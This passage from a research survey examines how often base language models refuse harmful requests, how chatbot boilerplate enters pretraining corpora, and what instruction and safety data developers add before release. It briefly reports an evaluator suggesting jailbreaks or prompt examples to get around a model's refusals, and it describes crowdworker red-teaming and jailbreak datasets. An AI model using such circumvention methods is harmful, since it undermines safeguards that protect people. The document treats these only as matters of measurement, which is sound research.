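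Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Peng and colleagues gave the same 200 requests to three base models, so it is reasonable to say that Qwen3.5-9B refused far more than Ministral 3 8B in that test. The order might change with a different prompt. To test this fairly, researchers could give each base model several formats, such as plain speaker labels, its own chat template and a description of an assistant, and report nonsense separately from both refusal and compliance.

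### The base model as the untrained comparison

Researchers often use a base model as the baseline when they study what safety training does. Kim and Kim, for example, studied which parts of a safety example make a model refuse too much. They used four base models in their training experiments to "minimize confounding effects from prior instruction tuning". One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had refused nearly half of the harmful requests in the direct test above, before any tuning.

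Their main conclusions hold even if the base model already tended to refuse. They trained copies of the same base model on different versions of the safety examples, so every copy started with the same tendency, and differences between the copies can still be credited to the examples. However, the examples alone can't be credited with the absolute level of safety. After training on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 refusals that each gave a reason, the Llama model complied with only 2% of the requests in one harmful set, and some unknown part of that result came from the base model.

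A control without refusals in the training data helps to separate refusals learned in pretraining from those learned in tuning. When An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary exchanges written by people, it refused 22% of unsafe requests on average. When they added 100 requests paired with refusals, it refused 87%. The added examples therefore raised the rate by about 65 points, not the full 87 that a starting rate of zero would imply. The control is imperfect, because ordinary exchanges teach a model to be helpful and may weaken some of the tendency to refuse that it learned in pretraining.

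When a base model already refuses almost everything, comparing it with its chat version can understate the effect of post-training. The chat version of Qwen3.5-9B refused only five more requests than the base version, but the base version already refused 97.5% of them, so there was hardly any room to improve on direct requests. Post-training might still have made the refusals more reliable with other prompts or better explained, which this test doesn't measure.

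The same difficulty affects work on a model's internals. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect refusal from a model's activations, and measured what safety training had added by how much the classifiers' accuracy rose from the base version to the safety-trained version. For Qwen3.5-9B the gain was small, and they concluded that its base version already contained substantial information about refusal. They also point out that the gain depends on how much a base model learned about safety during pretraining. A small gain can therefore mean that safety training added little, or that the base model had already learned much of what it teaches.

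Refusals could also make a model look less capable than it is in tests of dangerous capabilities, if evaluators assume that a model without safety training always answers as well as it can. In the discussion of the 2024 results, one participant suggested getting around the refusals with jailbreaks or example answers in the prompt. Another, who had run such evaluations, replied that these methods usually produced weaker answers than fine-tuning the model to cooperate, especially for extreme requests. He was speaking from personal experience and cited no published data, but his claim would be easy to check by scoring the same base model's answers after each treatment.

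## Did GPT-3 davinci and other base models from before ChatGPT refuse too?

Some of them did. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 comparison, and Pythia 12B refused 13% to 100%, depending on the prompt. No refusal rate on a modern set of harmful requests has turned up for davinci, the largest version of GPT-3. The closest evidence comes from outputs that OpenAI published in 2022 and Anthropic's experiments with its own early models.

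### LLaMA 1 7B

ChatGPT's output is very unlikely to be in LLaMA 1's training data. Meta's web crawls all date from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other sources, such as books and code from GitHub, would rarely contain a chatbot's refusals.

LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, and many were incompetent refusals. Its chat version, Vicuna 7B v1.1, gave long moral explanations. Vicuna's style comes largely from ChatGPT, because its developers fine-tuned LLaMA 1 on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The two newer base models in the same test often refused much as a chat model would. LLaMA 1 refused about as often as they did, but worded its refusals differently.

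### Pythia 12B

Pythia learned from the Pile, a public text collection released in 2020. The commenter who tested it reported only percentages. If the test used the same 100 requests as the main comparison, the 13% rate means 13 refusals, and the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With bare "User" and "Assistant" labels, the model refused 13 times out of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%. With an added sentence about a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all 100 times, and the interval starts at about 96%. Chance can't explain the gap between the two prompts.

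Chance can't easily explain the gap between Pythia and LLaMA 1 either, although the prompts for both models contained little more than speaker labels. Pythia often wrote nonsense after those labels, and a stock-phrase rule doesn't count nonsense as a refusal. Another participant in the discussion searched the Pile for the kind of refusal Pythia wrote and found none. Pythia may have assembled its refusal from more ordinary ways of turning someone down.

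The speaker labels themselves probably matter. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports in an appendix that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but it tested them with nothing before the instruction. Without a speaker label, an instruction could be a heading or a list item, and a refusal would not naturally follow either. The team that built on this work, also in 2024, added speaker labels and found refusals.

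### Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B

The 2024 team credited an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), with evidence of refusals from two more base models, but the paper's published numbers count harmful answers rather than refusals. The researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers with a 5 counted as harmful. The researchers also ran the test with the first words of a refusal already written, so that the model had to continue from there.

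| Model | Base, no opening supplied | Base, after "I apologize" | Base, after "I apologize, but I cannot" | Chat version, no opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% harmful | 14.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 85.4% harmful | 14.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

If GPT-4 graded correctly, subtracting the first column from 100 gives an upper limit on each model's refusal rate, which is 31.4% for Llama 2 and 14.6% for Gemma 1. The true rates may be lower because the remainders also include nonsense, irrelevant text and partly harmful answers with a grade of 2, 3 or 4. The claim that both models do refuse comes from the 2024 team's correspondence with one of the researchers and did not include a rate.

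Llama 2's training data ends before ChatGPT, and Gemma 1's ends in 2023. Gemma 1 gave more harmful answers than Llama 2, which is the opposite of what one would expect if newer data always made base models more cautious. But a more capable model writes more complete harmful answers where a weaker one rambles, so the difference may reflect capability more than a lower tendency to refuse.

The columns with supplied openings are more informative about older models. The base Llama 2 had little or no chatbot text in its training data, yet its responses were almost always harmless when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot". It evidently could continue a refusal but didn't begin one often enough. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. Qi and colleagues argue that declining to help after such an opening is a natural pattern in language, which a model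 should learn in pretraining.

Chat models begin refusals so predictably that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* estimates refusal using only the probabilities of the response's first token. For Gemma chat models, it checks only the token "I". This method would work badly on an older base model, where "I" could just as well begin an anecdote or a forum reply.

### Anthropic's early models

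Before ChatGPT, researchers who wanted an assistant often made one by prompting a base model. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters trained mostly on filtered web text and books. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an always polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request, but the models still "often actively avoided engaging in harmful behaviors", which the researchers attributed to the personality the prompt conveyed.

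This is much like Pythia's behavior with the description of a polite assistant, and it came from different models and a different prompt. But it is an informal observation without a refusal rate. For measurement, Askell and colleagues wrote about 50 comparisons on harmlessness, each with a better and a worse response to a query, and checked which response the model favored. They scored a response a to a query q by

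I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

The score measures how much the query raises the probability of the response. Long responses have low probabilities because they have many tokens, and dividing by P(a) corrects for that. The prompt improved the harmlessness results, and larger models tended to do better with it. These scores don't translate into refusal rates, because a polite refusal may score higher than a harmful answer even if the model would write neither on its own.

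A year later, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful statements out of models in this family. Some conversations used the 14-conversation prompt, and others used a "plain" model, prompted with one example conversation to establish the format. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and their ratings showed no discernible difference between the two. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the fixed test prompts in their earlier work were less adversarial than a person in conversation.

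The assistant prompt may still have produced refusals, since the design of the test would have hidden many of them. In each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. If a model refused half the time, independently in each response, a worker would see two refusals in only a quarter of turns, and all eight responses in a four-turn conversation would be refusals about 0.4% of the time. A model with LLaMA 1's refusal rate could therefore have seemed easy to attack.

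Failed attacks aren't necessarily refusals either, because the model could also have changed the subject or written gibberish. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across all the models in the study. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate a sample of the conversations again, agreement on what counted as success was fairly low.

### GPT-3 davinci

The most direct evidence on davinci comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, which compares InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before any training to follow instructions. The main text prints four of GPT-3's outputs beside InstructGPT's, and none of them is a refusal. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked what a list in some code was for, it wrote four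 multiple-choice options. Asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it wrote a dialogue about the flavor of the awakened mind. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said that the pumpkin is a strong magnet.

None of these outputs is a refusal, contains a disclaimer, or mentions an AI. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate certain behaviors but didn't pick among the outputs. All four prompts are harmless requests, so the examples mainly show how easily davinci treated a request as something other than a message to an assistant.

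One test gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models, and told them to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT leaned toward declining, while GPT-3 was worse at this. Declining out of uncertainty is closer to refusing because of inability than to refusing on moral grounds, so the result is little evidence of how GPT-3 handled harmful requests. It does suggest that GPT-3 didn't refuse readily, even when given the words to use.

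OpenAI also had people label outputs for features such as harmful advice and moral judgment. Most of these features, including moral judgment, were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to show a significant difference between the models. This is weak evidence that both davinci and InstructGPT rarely moralized. The prompts were mostly everyday tasks such as brainstorming and writing, where moral judgments would rarely come up.

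OpenAI had little reason to count refusals at the time. Labelers put helpfulness first during training, and OpenAI allowed InstructGPT to give harmful or dishonest answers if users asked for them. The researchers left refusals for later work. The InstructGPT output that people posted before ChatGPT's release would therefore have contained fewer refusals than ChatGPT's output did.

No one has measured how davinci responds to the 2024 requests, so its behavior can only be inferred. Given only the request, it would probably have continued with more requests or an unrelated document fairly often. Given a prompt describing a polite AI assistant, it may well have refused often, because Pythia did, and Anthropic's models avoided harm with a prompt that never showed a refusal.

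### The later davinci-002

OpenAI released davinci-002 in 2023 to replace its original GPT-3 base models. It is a different model from davinci, and OpenAI listed its training data as ending in September 2021, about two years later than davinci's. Its training data therefore predates ChatGPT, although the model was released after ChatGPT. It is also easy to confuse with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so a refusal from text-davinci-002 would not be evidence about base models.

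Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, call davinci-002 a relatively "clean" base model and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests spread radioactive contamination. They contrast it with newer Llama and Mistral base models, which may have learned from other models' output. They base this judgment on the model's history, not on an inspection of its data.

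The experiment gave each model the first 500 words of a human-written text and compared the style of its continuation with the rest of the original. Part of an essay or a chapter of fiction rarely prompts a model to respond as an assistant, so the experiment can compare styles but doesn't measure how often models refuse. Getting the missing baseline for OpenAI's models would still require testing davinci-002 on a set of harmful requests, and even that would not measure how often GPT-3 davinci refused.

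### Refusals then and now

Newer base models have had both low and high refusal rates. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which introduces a method for making a model safer while it generates text, reports that a "Base" version of Llama 3.1 8B gave stock-phrase refusals to 17.5% of 520 requests from the benchmark AdvBench and 13.8% of requests in a second set. If "Base" means the pretrained checkpoint, this is the same model that refused 47.5% of requests in the test by Peng and colleagues, but here it refused about as rarely as Pythia.

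| Base model | Data from before ChatGPT? | Refused | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Yes | 13% | Speaker labels only |
| Pythia 12B | Yes | 100% | Labels and a description of an AI assistant |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Yes | About 50% | Speaker labels only |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | At most 31% | Answers without the top harm grade, Qi and colleagues |
| Gemma 1 7B | No | At most 15% | Answers without the top harm grade, Qi and colleagues |
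| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 47.5% | Direct requests, Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, if "Base" means pretrained | No | 13.8% and 17.5% | Stock phrases, *ALIGNBEAM* |
| Ministral 3 8B | No | 29.5% | Direct requests, Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 97.5% | Direct requests, Peng and colleagues |

The older and newer models overlap almost completely. Only Qwen3.5-9B is far above the range that older models reached without a description of an assistant. Comparing the two groups' averages wouldn't show a reliable trend, because only two older models have an actual refusal count. Those counts are 37 points apart, so one more older model could change the average a lot.

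There is better evidence for a change in the kind of refusal than in the overall rate. The older models often claimed ignorance or gave a short no, while some of the newer ones refuse in a chat model's phrasing and give reasons. Even this evidence comes from reading the outputs of a handful of models, since nobody seems to have published separate counts of moral and incompetent refusals. Moral refusals could have become more common without raising the overall rate if incompetent refusals became rarer at the same time.

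### Boilerplate then and now

There is even less data on assistant boilerplate. In the DeepSeek V3.1 Base samples, at least 2% of completions to prompts that named a fictional or future chatbot included a stock self-description as an AI. No comparable figure exists for davinci. The four outputs in the main text of the InstructGPT paper contain no boilerplate, but if the true rate were 2%, four samples would contain none 92% of the time.

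Older models probably rarely produced "As an AI language model" because their training data held almost no examples of it to copy. They could still describe themselves as AIs when the prompt gave them that role. Askell and colleagues worried that their prompted models, by imitating their training data, might imply that they could do things like book a flight. ChatGPT's boilerplate makes the opposite mistake by listing things that an AI cannot do.

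## How much chatbot text reaches training data through the web?

Recognizable chatbot boilerplate is very rare in the only post-ChatGPT corpus for which a published count has turned up. Šekrst found "as an AI language model" 742 times in Dolma v1.7, an open collection of about 2.6 trillion tokens. Text that a language model wrote without leaving such obvious traces is much more common, and by August 2026 nearly a quarter of web pages contained some. For refusals, the boilerplate count matters more, because a chatbot's article about garden furniture can teach a base model a style of writing but contains no example of declining a request.

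### How chatbot answers get onto web pages

In April 2023, Matthew Gault searched Amazon for "as an AI language model" and found it in many user reviews. His report, Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet and It Has an Obvious Tell*, quotes a review of a waist trimmer that begins "Yes, as an AI language model, I can definitely write a positive product review". The reviewer had pasted in the chatbot's whole reply, including the part meant for the person who asked for it. CNBC found similar reviews of car batteries and children's textbooks, most of which opened with the phrase, according to Gizmodo.

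Sellers and bloggers made the same mistake. In January 2024, the Anchorage Daily News (2024) described an Amazon product with a chatbot's apology as its name, a reply on X that cited OpenAI's use policy, and a Medium post that opened by declining to write promotional content. Gault also described a spam network of at least 59,645 Twitter accounts that an online researcher had found. The accounts that the researcher flagged had recently posted an apology for being unable to generate offensive content. Fortune (2024) reported that fraud researchers at DoubleVerify had counted more than three times as many apps with AI-generated fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023, and that some of those reviews included "I am a language model".

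These reports show that the route exists but not how much text passes through it, because they cover only cases that somebody noticed. Filippo Menczer, who studies social media at Indiana University, told Gault that such slips probably reveal only a tiny part of what spammers generate.

People also write "As an AI language model" themselves. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* traces the phrase's use as a joke to February 2023, when Elon Musk reposted a meme that used it. Gault's article contains the phrase seven times, so a corpus that includes it gains seven matches from a page a journalist wrote. A base model could learn both the phrase and its association with ChatGPT from such pages.

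A pasted review or blog post usually contains the chatbot's answer without the user's request. Shared transcripts are closer to what a model would need to learn to refuse, because they show both the request and the refusal. The missing request may matter less than it seems, since An and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers alone made some base models refuse far more unsafe requests. No one seems to have counted how many complete exchanges of a request and a refusal a large web corpus contains.

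### From a web page to a corpus

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. Each new crawl contains 200 to 400 tebibytes of text, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of how it built an open training corpus. The famous examples may be missing from such archives, because site owners can tell crawlers to stay away and moderators delete some content. Amazon told Gault that it removes fake reviews, and Twitter suspended the spam accounts he found.

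*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes how Microsoft ran its own crawler, converted the pages to plain text and then reduced the collection in stages. It gives page counts for most of the later steps.

| Stage of Microsoft's own crawl | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled and converted to text | 1.2 trillion |
| After filters for policy, adult content and blocked sites | 794 billion |
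| After removal of exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 190 billion, of which 73.4 billion in English |
| English general web pages after quality filters | 4.6 billion |

About 6% of the English pages left after deduplication passed the quality filters. Developers order these steps differently. According to *OLMo* (2024), the Dolma pipeline filters by language, quality and content before it removes duplicates and mixes the sources.

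Deduplication has a large effect on repeated refusals. For near-duplicates, Microsoft estimates the similarity of two pages as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of short text sequences on each page. It treats pages with a similarity of 0.8 or more as duplicates. If thousands of accounts post the same apology and nothing else, the similarity is 1 and a single copy remains. The Twitter network's tens of thousands of accounts might therefore have added only a handful of documents to a training corpus. But if two 1,000-word blog posts share nothing except a 20-word apology, their similarity is about 0.01, and both stay. Deduplication removes bulk spam and leaves the refusals that people have pasted into otherwise different pages.

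Microsoft also removes lines that recur across many pages, such as menus and footers. That step could delete a stock refusal that appears word for word on enough sites, although the report doesn't discuss this case.

The last step is sampling. Developers give each source a share of the training run, and they may go through a small, valued source several times. The number of times a model meets a phrase is then

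E = Σ cₛ × (wₛT / Nₛ)

where cₛ is the number of times the phrase occurs in source s, wₛ is the source's share of the run, T is the length of the run in tokens, and Nₛ is the size of the source. Suppose a forum archive of 50 billion tokens contains the phrase 100 times. If it makes up 1% of a 15-trillion-token run, the model goes through it three times and meets the phrase 300 times. A count in the stored corpus can therefore be too low or too high as a measure of what the model saw.

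### Which filters catch it

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text several common filters keep from a sample of Common Crawl. They didn't test chatbot text, so the last column of the table is inferred from each filter's rule.

| Filter | What it checks | Text kept | Likely effect on a pasted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A classifier's score for English | 28.2% | Keeps it if the page is in English |
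| Repetition | The share of repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% | Removes pages that repeat one apology many times |
| Stop words | At least two uses of common words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% | Keeps nearly all |
| RefinedWeb | The filters above and similar ones | 13% | Keeps refusals on ordinary pages |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | Depends mostly on the rest of the page |

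These filters have little to do with chatbots, as the stop-word rule shows. The waist trimmer review contains only one word from the list, "the", so it would fail if it stood alone on a page. Gault's other example, "As an AI language model, I do not have personal experience with using products", would pass because it contains "have" and "with". On a real product page, the other text would contain enough stop words for both to pass.

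Quality classifiers are stricter. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that model-based filters like those used for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu remove about 90% of the data. Microsoft scores pages for writing quality, information density, educational value, factual reliability and other criteria, and drops the lowest 70% of English pages. A page containing only an error message would score badly. A clear, well-organized explanation from a chatbot would probably score well, even if it ended with a disclaimer, and so would a transcript in which an assistant politely explains why it won't help.

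Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models trained for long enough learned more from the unfiltered sample than from any filtered version. If developers respond by loosening their filters, more pasted chatbot text will get through. But the sample came from DCLM-Pool, which contains Common Crawl text from before 2023, so the experiments provide little evidence about crawls full of AI-written pages.

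DCLM is useful for studying refusals because its 240 trillion tokens of web text stop at the end of 2022, so they could include only one month of ChatGPT's output. A base model whose web text came entirely from DCLM would have had almost no chance of learning refusals from pages that quoted ChatGPT, however that text was filtered.

### Counting a phrase in trillions of tokens

Most developers don't release their training data, which was one reason that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published theirs in *Dolma*. Even when the data is available, searching trillions of tokens from start to finish for every new phrase is slow. *What's In My Big Data?* introduces WIMBD, a tool that counts by dividing the corpus among many processes and adding up their tallies, and searches using an index that lists the documents containing each word. The researchers applied it to ten corpora, including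 the Pile and RedPajama, and found a surprising amount of duplicate, synthetic and low-quality text, though synthetic text is a much broader category than assistant boilerplate.

Šekrst used another tool, infini-gram, which sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there. All the places where "as an AI language model" begins are next to each other in the sorted list. The tool finds the first and the last, and

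count = last position − first position + 1

It finds each end by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain that end, so each search of 2.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

Her searches distinguished capital from small letters, so she looked up each phrase both ways, and with both straight and curly apostrophes. The counts leave out other spellings, such as the title capitalization that Know Your Meme mostly uses for the phrase. The table gives her counts per billion tokens in two pretraining corpora and in the instruction data used to post-train OLMo 2.

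| Phrase | The Pile (2020) | Dolma v1.7 | OLMo 2 instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile. At Dolma's rate, it would have appeared about 109 times, so its absence can't be chance. The phrase evidently entered web text after 2020. "I am an AI" is a worse marker of chatbot output because it already appears 95 times in the Pile.

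The count of 742 probably understates the number of refusals. A search for "as an AI language model" would find only one of the three examples in the Anchorage Daily News, the product name, and would miss the other two, which are plainly ChatGPT refusals. But the count also includes quotations in news stories, jokes, and perhaps transcripts that came with a dataset instead of a web crawl. Dolma's paper appeared only 15 months after ChatGPT's release, so much of the dataset's web text is probably older than the chatbot.

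No published count of the phrase in FineWeb or RedPajama has turned up, though anyone with a copy of either corpus could produce one.

### From a rate to a number of examples

A tiny share of a very large corpus can still be a lot of text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. At 1,000 tokens a document, that is 15 billion documents. If one document in a million contained a chatbot refusal, the corpus would include 15,000 such documents, more examples than some developers use to teach refusals in post-training.

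The figure of one in a million is an assumption, and the Dolma count suggests a lower rate for the stock phrase. Dolma contains the phrase 742 times in 2.6 trillion tokens, so at the same rate a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain it about 4,300 times. That is one document in 3.5 million if documents average 1,000 tokens and each occurrence is in a different document. Web pages in Dolma average closer to 580 tokens, which would lower the share of documents affected but not the number of occurrences. Newer crawls should contain the phrase more often, but even at ten times Dolma's rate it would be more than 900 times rarer than in OLMo 2's instruction data.

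The total number of examples is a poor guide to what a model learns. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining. Those tokens would have included "as an AI language model" about 1,100 times if Dolma v1.7 were representative of the actual data, which Šekrst describes as only approximately true. The instruction data contained the phrase a similar number of times, 1,737. Yet at the end of the main part of pretraining, the base model claimed to be an AI in only 1.8% of its continuations. After supervised fine-tuning, the share was 7.1% with the same plain-text prompts and 31.1% with the chat template.

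Two differences probably explain this. The instruction data is only about 0.65 billion tokens, so the phrase was more than 9,000 times as dense there. It also appeared there mainly where an assistant was answering a user, whereas in the web text it was mixed in with product listings and articles about chatbots. Stock phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "asked the chatbot", occur 1,415 times in Dolma, nearly twice as often as the boilerplate phrase. Šekrst was surprised that OLMo 2's stock denials did not increase during pretraining, and concluded that the model had learned to depict a chatbot without speaking as one by default.

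A larger model may learn more from rare examples. Her result also concerns self-description, and refusals may need fewer examples because a base model can already draw on the ways humans decline, as LLaMA 1 and Pythia did.

### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of crawlable web pages with AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. The estimate comes from running several AI detectors on more than 5 million such pages from 2019 to 2026.

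Detectors make two kinds of mistake, so the share of pages that they flag isn't the share that contains AI text. If a detector catches a fraction t of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, the flagged share q and the true share p are related by

q = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (t − f)

If a detector catches 90% of chatbot-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and flags 24% of all pages, the true share of chatbot-written pages is 25%. If the false alarm rate is really 6%, the true share is about 21%. With millions of pages, uncertainty about these two rates matters much more than sampling error. The researchers corrected for both kinds of error, let the error rates differ between groups of pages, and carried the remaining uncertainty into their estimates. Pages from 2019 are a useful check because nearly everything a detector flags there is a false alarm.

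The 25% is the share of pages that contain AI text, which may be only one paragraph, so the share of words is presumably lower. The 25% is also an average, and the share varied widely across the web. English pages had more AI text than pages in other languages, and .com sites had much more than .gov or .edu sites. AI text was most common on the pages with the fewest connections to the rest of the web, which drove much of the growth, and least common on the best-connected pages. A developer who favors well-linked sites would therefore collect less of it than the average suggests.

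Filtering could push the share in either direction. If filters keep a fraction a of AI pages and h of human pages, the AI share afterward is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)h)

If 25% of pages are AI-generated, a filter that keeps 20% of AI pages and 10% of human pages raises the AI share to 40%. These survival rates are hypothetical, but filtering could have this effect because quality classifiers favor fluent, well-organized text. None of the sources here measures the AI share of a filtered training corpus or of Common Crawl.

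This estimate is also more than a million times the share of Dolma documents that contain "as an AI language model". The two figures come from different years, so the ratio is rough, but most AI-written pages evidently contain no boilerplate. Even if a quarter of the web is partly AI-written, it doesn't follow that a quarter of it could teach a model to refuse.

### Developers who remove it

Microsoft AI says it tried to keep other models' output out of the pretraining data for MAI-Base-1, the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1. The web text runs to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, so a date cutoff couldn't exclude chatbot text. Microsoft scored pages with its own AI detector, inspected the results by hand to identify sites with extensive AI-generated content, and removed those sites.

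Filtering by site rather than by page limits the damage from false alarms. If Microsoft had deleted every flagged page, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human text could have removed more than a billion English pages by mistake. The disadvantage is that a mostly human site stays in, along with any chatbot answers pasted there. A shop with a few fake reviews or a forum with an occasional transcript would probably pass, and the press has reported the boilerplate on sites like these.

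Microsoft's other choices should also help limit chatbot text in its pretraining data. It used no open training datasets and excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where people share collections of chatbot conversations. It also did not use text from language models as pretraining data. Models helped select the data, but only by keeping or removing existing passages. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* places synthetic training data in post-training and lists quality classification and captioning among the uses of models in preparing the pretraining data.

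The protection looks less complete outside ordinary web pages. Microsoft describes filtering its PDFs, collected up to December 2025, for spam and poor quality, but mentions no AI detector. Its GitHub data, which runs to June 2025, includes comments and descriptions from pull requests (proposed changes to code), and its filters for generated code look for files that conventional software tools produce. Programmers were already using chatbots heavily by then, so the GitHub data probably includes some assistant text.

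Microsoft doesn't report the detector's error rates, the number of sites it removed or a phrase count for the finished corpus. Searching the 30 trillion tokens for "as an AI language model" would be an easy way to test the filtering. If the phrase were as common there as in Dolma, the search would find about 8,500 matches.

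## What instruction data and safety data do developers add before a base model is released?

Alibaba, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, all add instruction data before they release a base model. Google removes harmful text from its pretraining data. None of the four describes refusals as part of the training data for its base models, although the mid-training data for Olmo 3 probably contains more than 100,000 refusals. Research groups have trained small models on refusals written for pretraining, and their experiments are the clearest evidence of how such data changes a base model.

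### Instruction data in pretraining

In its Qwen2 report, Alibaba wrote that it adds "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to help the model follow instructions and learn tasks from examples in the prompt. It introduced this practice with the words "Similar to previous Qwen models", so Qwen 1.5 was probably trained this way too. One of the base models in the 2024 refusal test was a Qwen 1.5 model. Alibaba also used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text and to filter out poor text.

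Instruction data may contain no refusals, for example if it consists entirely of translations, summaries and quiz questions with compliant answers. But when a chat model writes the answers, it may decline some requests, and those refusals become training text unless someone filters them out.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists synthetic data in a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, which could mean requests with answers, rewritten web pages or both. The same passage says only that Qwen2.5's data had half as many tokens and covered 29 languages, neither of which bears on refusals. No technical report on Qwen3.5 has turned up. Its 9B base model refused 97.5% of harmful requests when Peng and colleagues asked directly, so the most striking refusal rate comes from a family whose data is largely unknown.

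*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), a later Qwen report on a programming model, gives more detail. The team gave web pages to a large Qwen chat model and had it write several questions and answers about each page. The chat model could decline to write about incoherent pages, and declining presumably added no text to the new model's training data. The team also added records of multi-step programming tasks to mid-training, and performance rose with the number of mid-training tokens.

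NVIDIA labels the instruction data in its pretraining mix "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides the pretraining data into fifteen categories, including "general-sft", "stem-sft" and "code-sft". *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) keeps these three categories in a larger mix, which NVIDIA used in two phases, first 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Singh describes the SFT categories as questions with answers, or conversations, that would normally belong to post-training.

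The amount of instruction data can be large. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that uses several of NVIDIA's public datasets. Its first training phase has about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes, of which 454 billion (1.97%) are "General SFT" and 351 billion (1.52%) are "Code-SFT". The "General SFT" part is about 700 times the size of the OLMo 2 post-training instruction data that Šekrst searched.

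*EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on another model that uses NVIDIA's SFT collection, describes the collection as code, mathematics, general knowledge and basic reasoning, written with DeepSeek and Qwen models. That description doesn't mention refusals. According to NVIDIA, the collection also includes multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, based on published datasets of everyday situations and social norms. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA added versions of these questions with step-by-step reasoning by a Qwen model. The questions could teach a base model to judge whether an action is acceptable, which is part of refusing on moral grounds, but the examples answer the questions rather than decline them. NVIDIA has released much of this data, so it would be easy to search for refusal phrases.

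Developers mostly explain these additions by their effect on capability. In one NVIDIA test, training on 100 billion tokens of a mix that included new synthetic questions and answers raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Singh gives another reason for "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Post-training data that looks very different from pretraining data can overload some subnetworks and leave others idle. Showing the model conversations during pretraining should reduce that problem.

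### OLMo: checking the added data for refusals

OLMo's training data is public, so outsiders can check what the added instructions contain. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, lists Flan, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and a mathematics mix as new sources in OLMo 2's mid-training. Flan consists mostly of older benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions, so it is an unlikely source of chatbot refusals.

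*Olmo 3* uses Flan again, for 5% of its 100 billion mid-training tokens. It also adds 1.1 billion tokens, or 1.45 million documents, from the instruction data for Tülu 3, a chat model from the same institute. This data does contain refusals. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on that model, describes safety datasets in the mix and finds that removing them lowers the safety score but leaves most other skills roughly unchanged. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which uses a combination of the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 data, names some of the contents:

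- WildJailbreak, with harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards
- WildGuardMix, with instructions about harmful interactions
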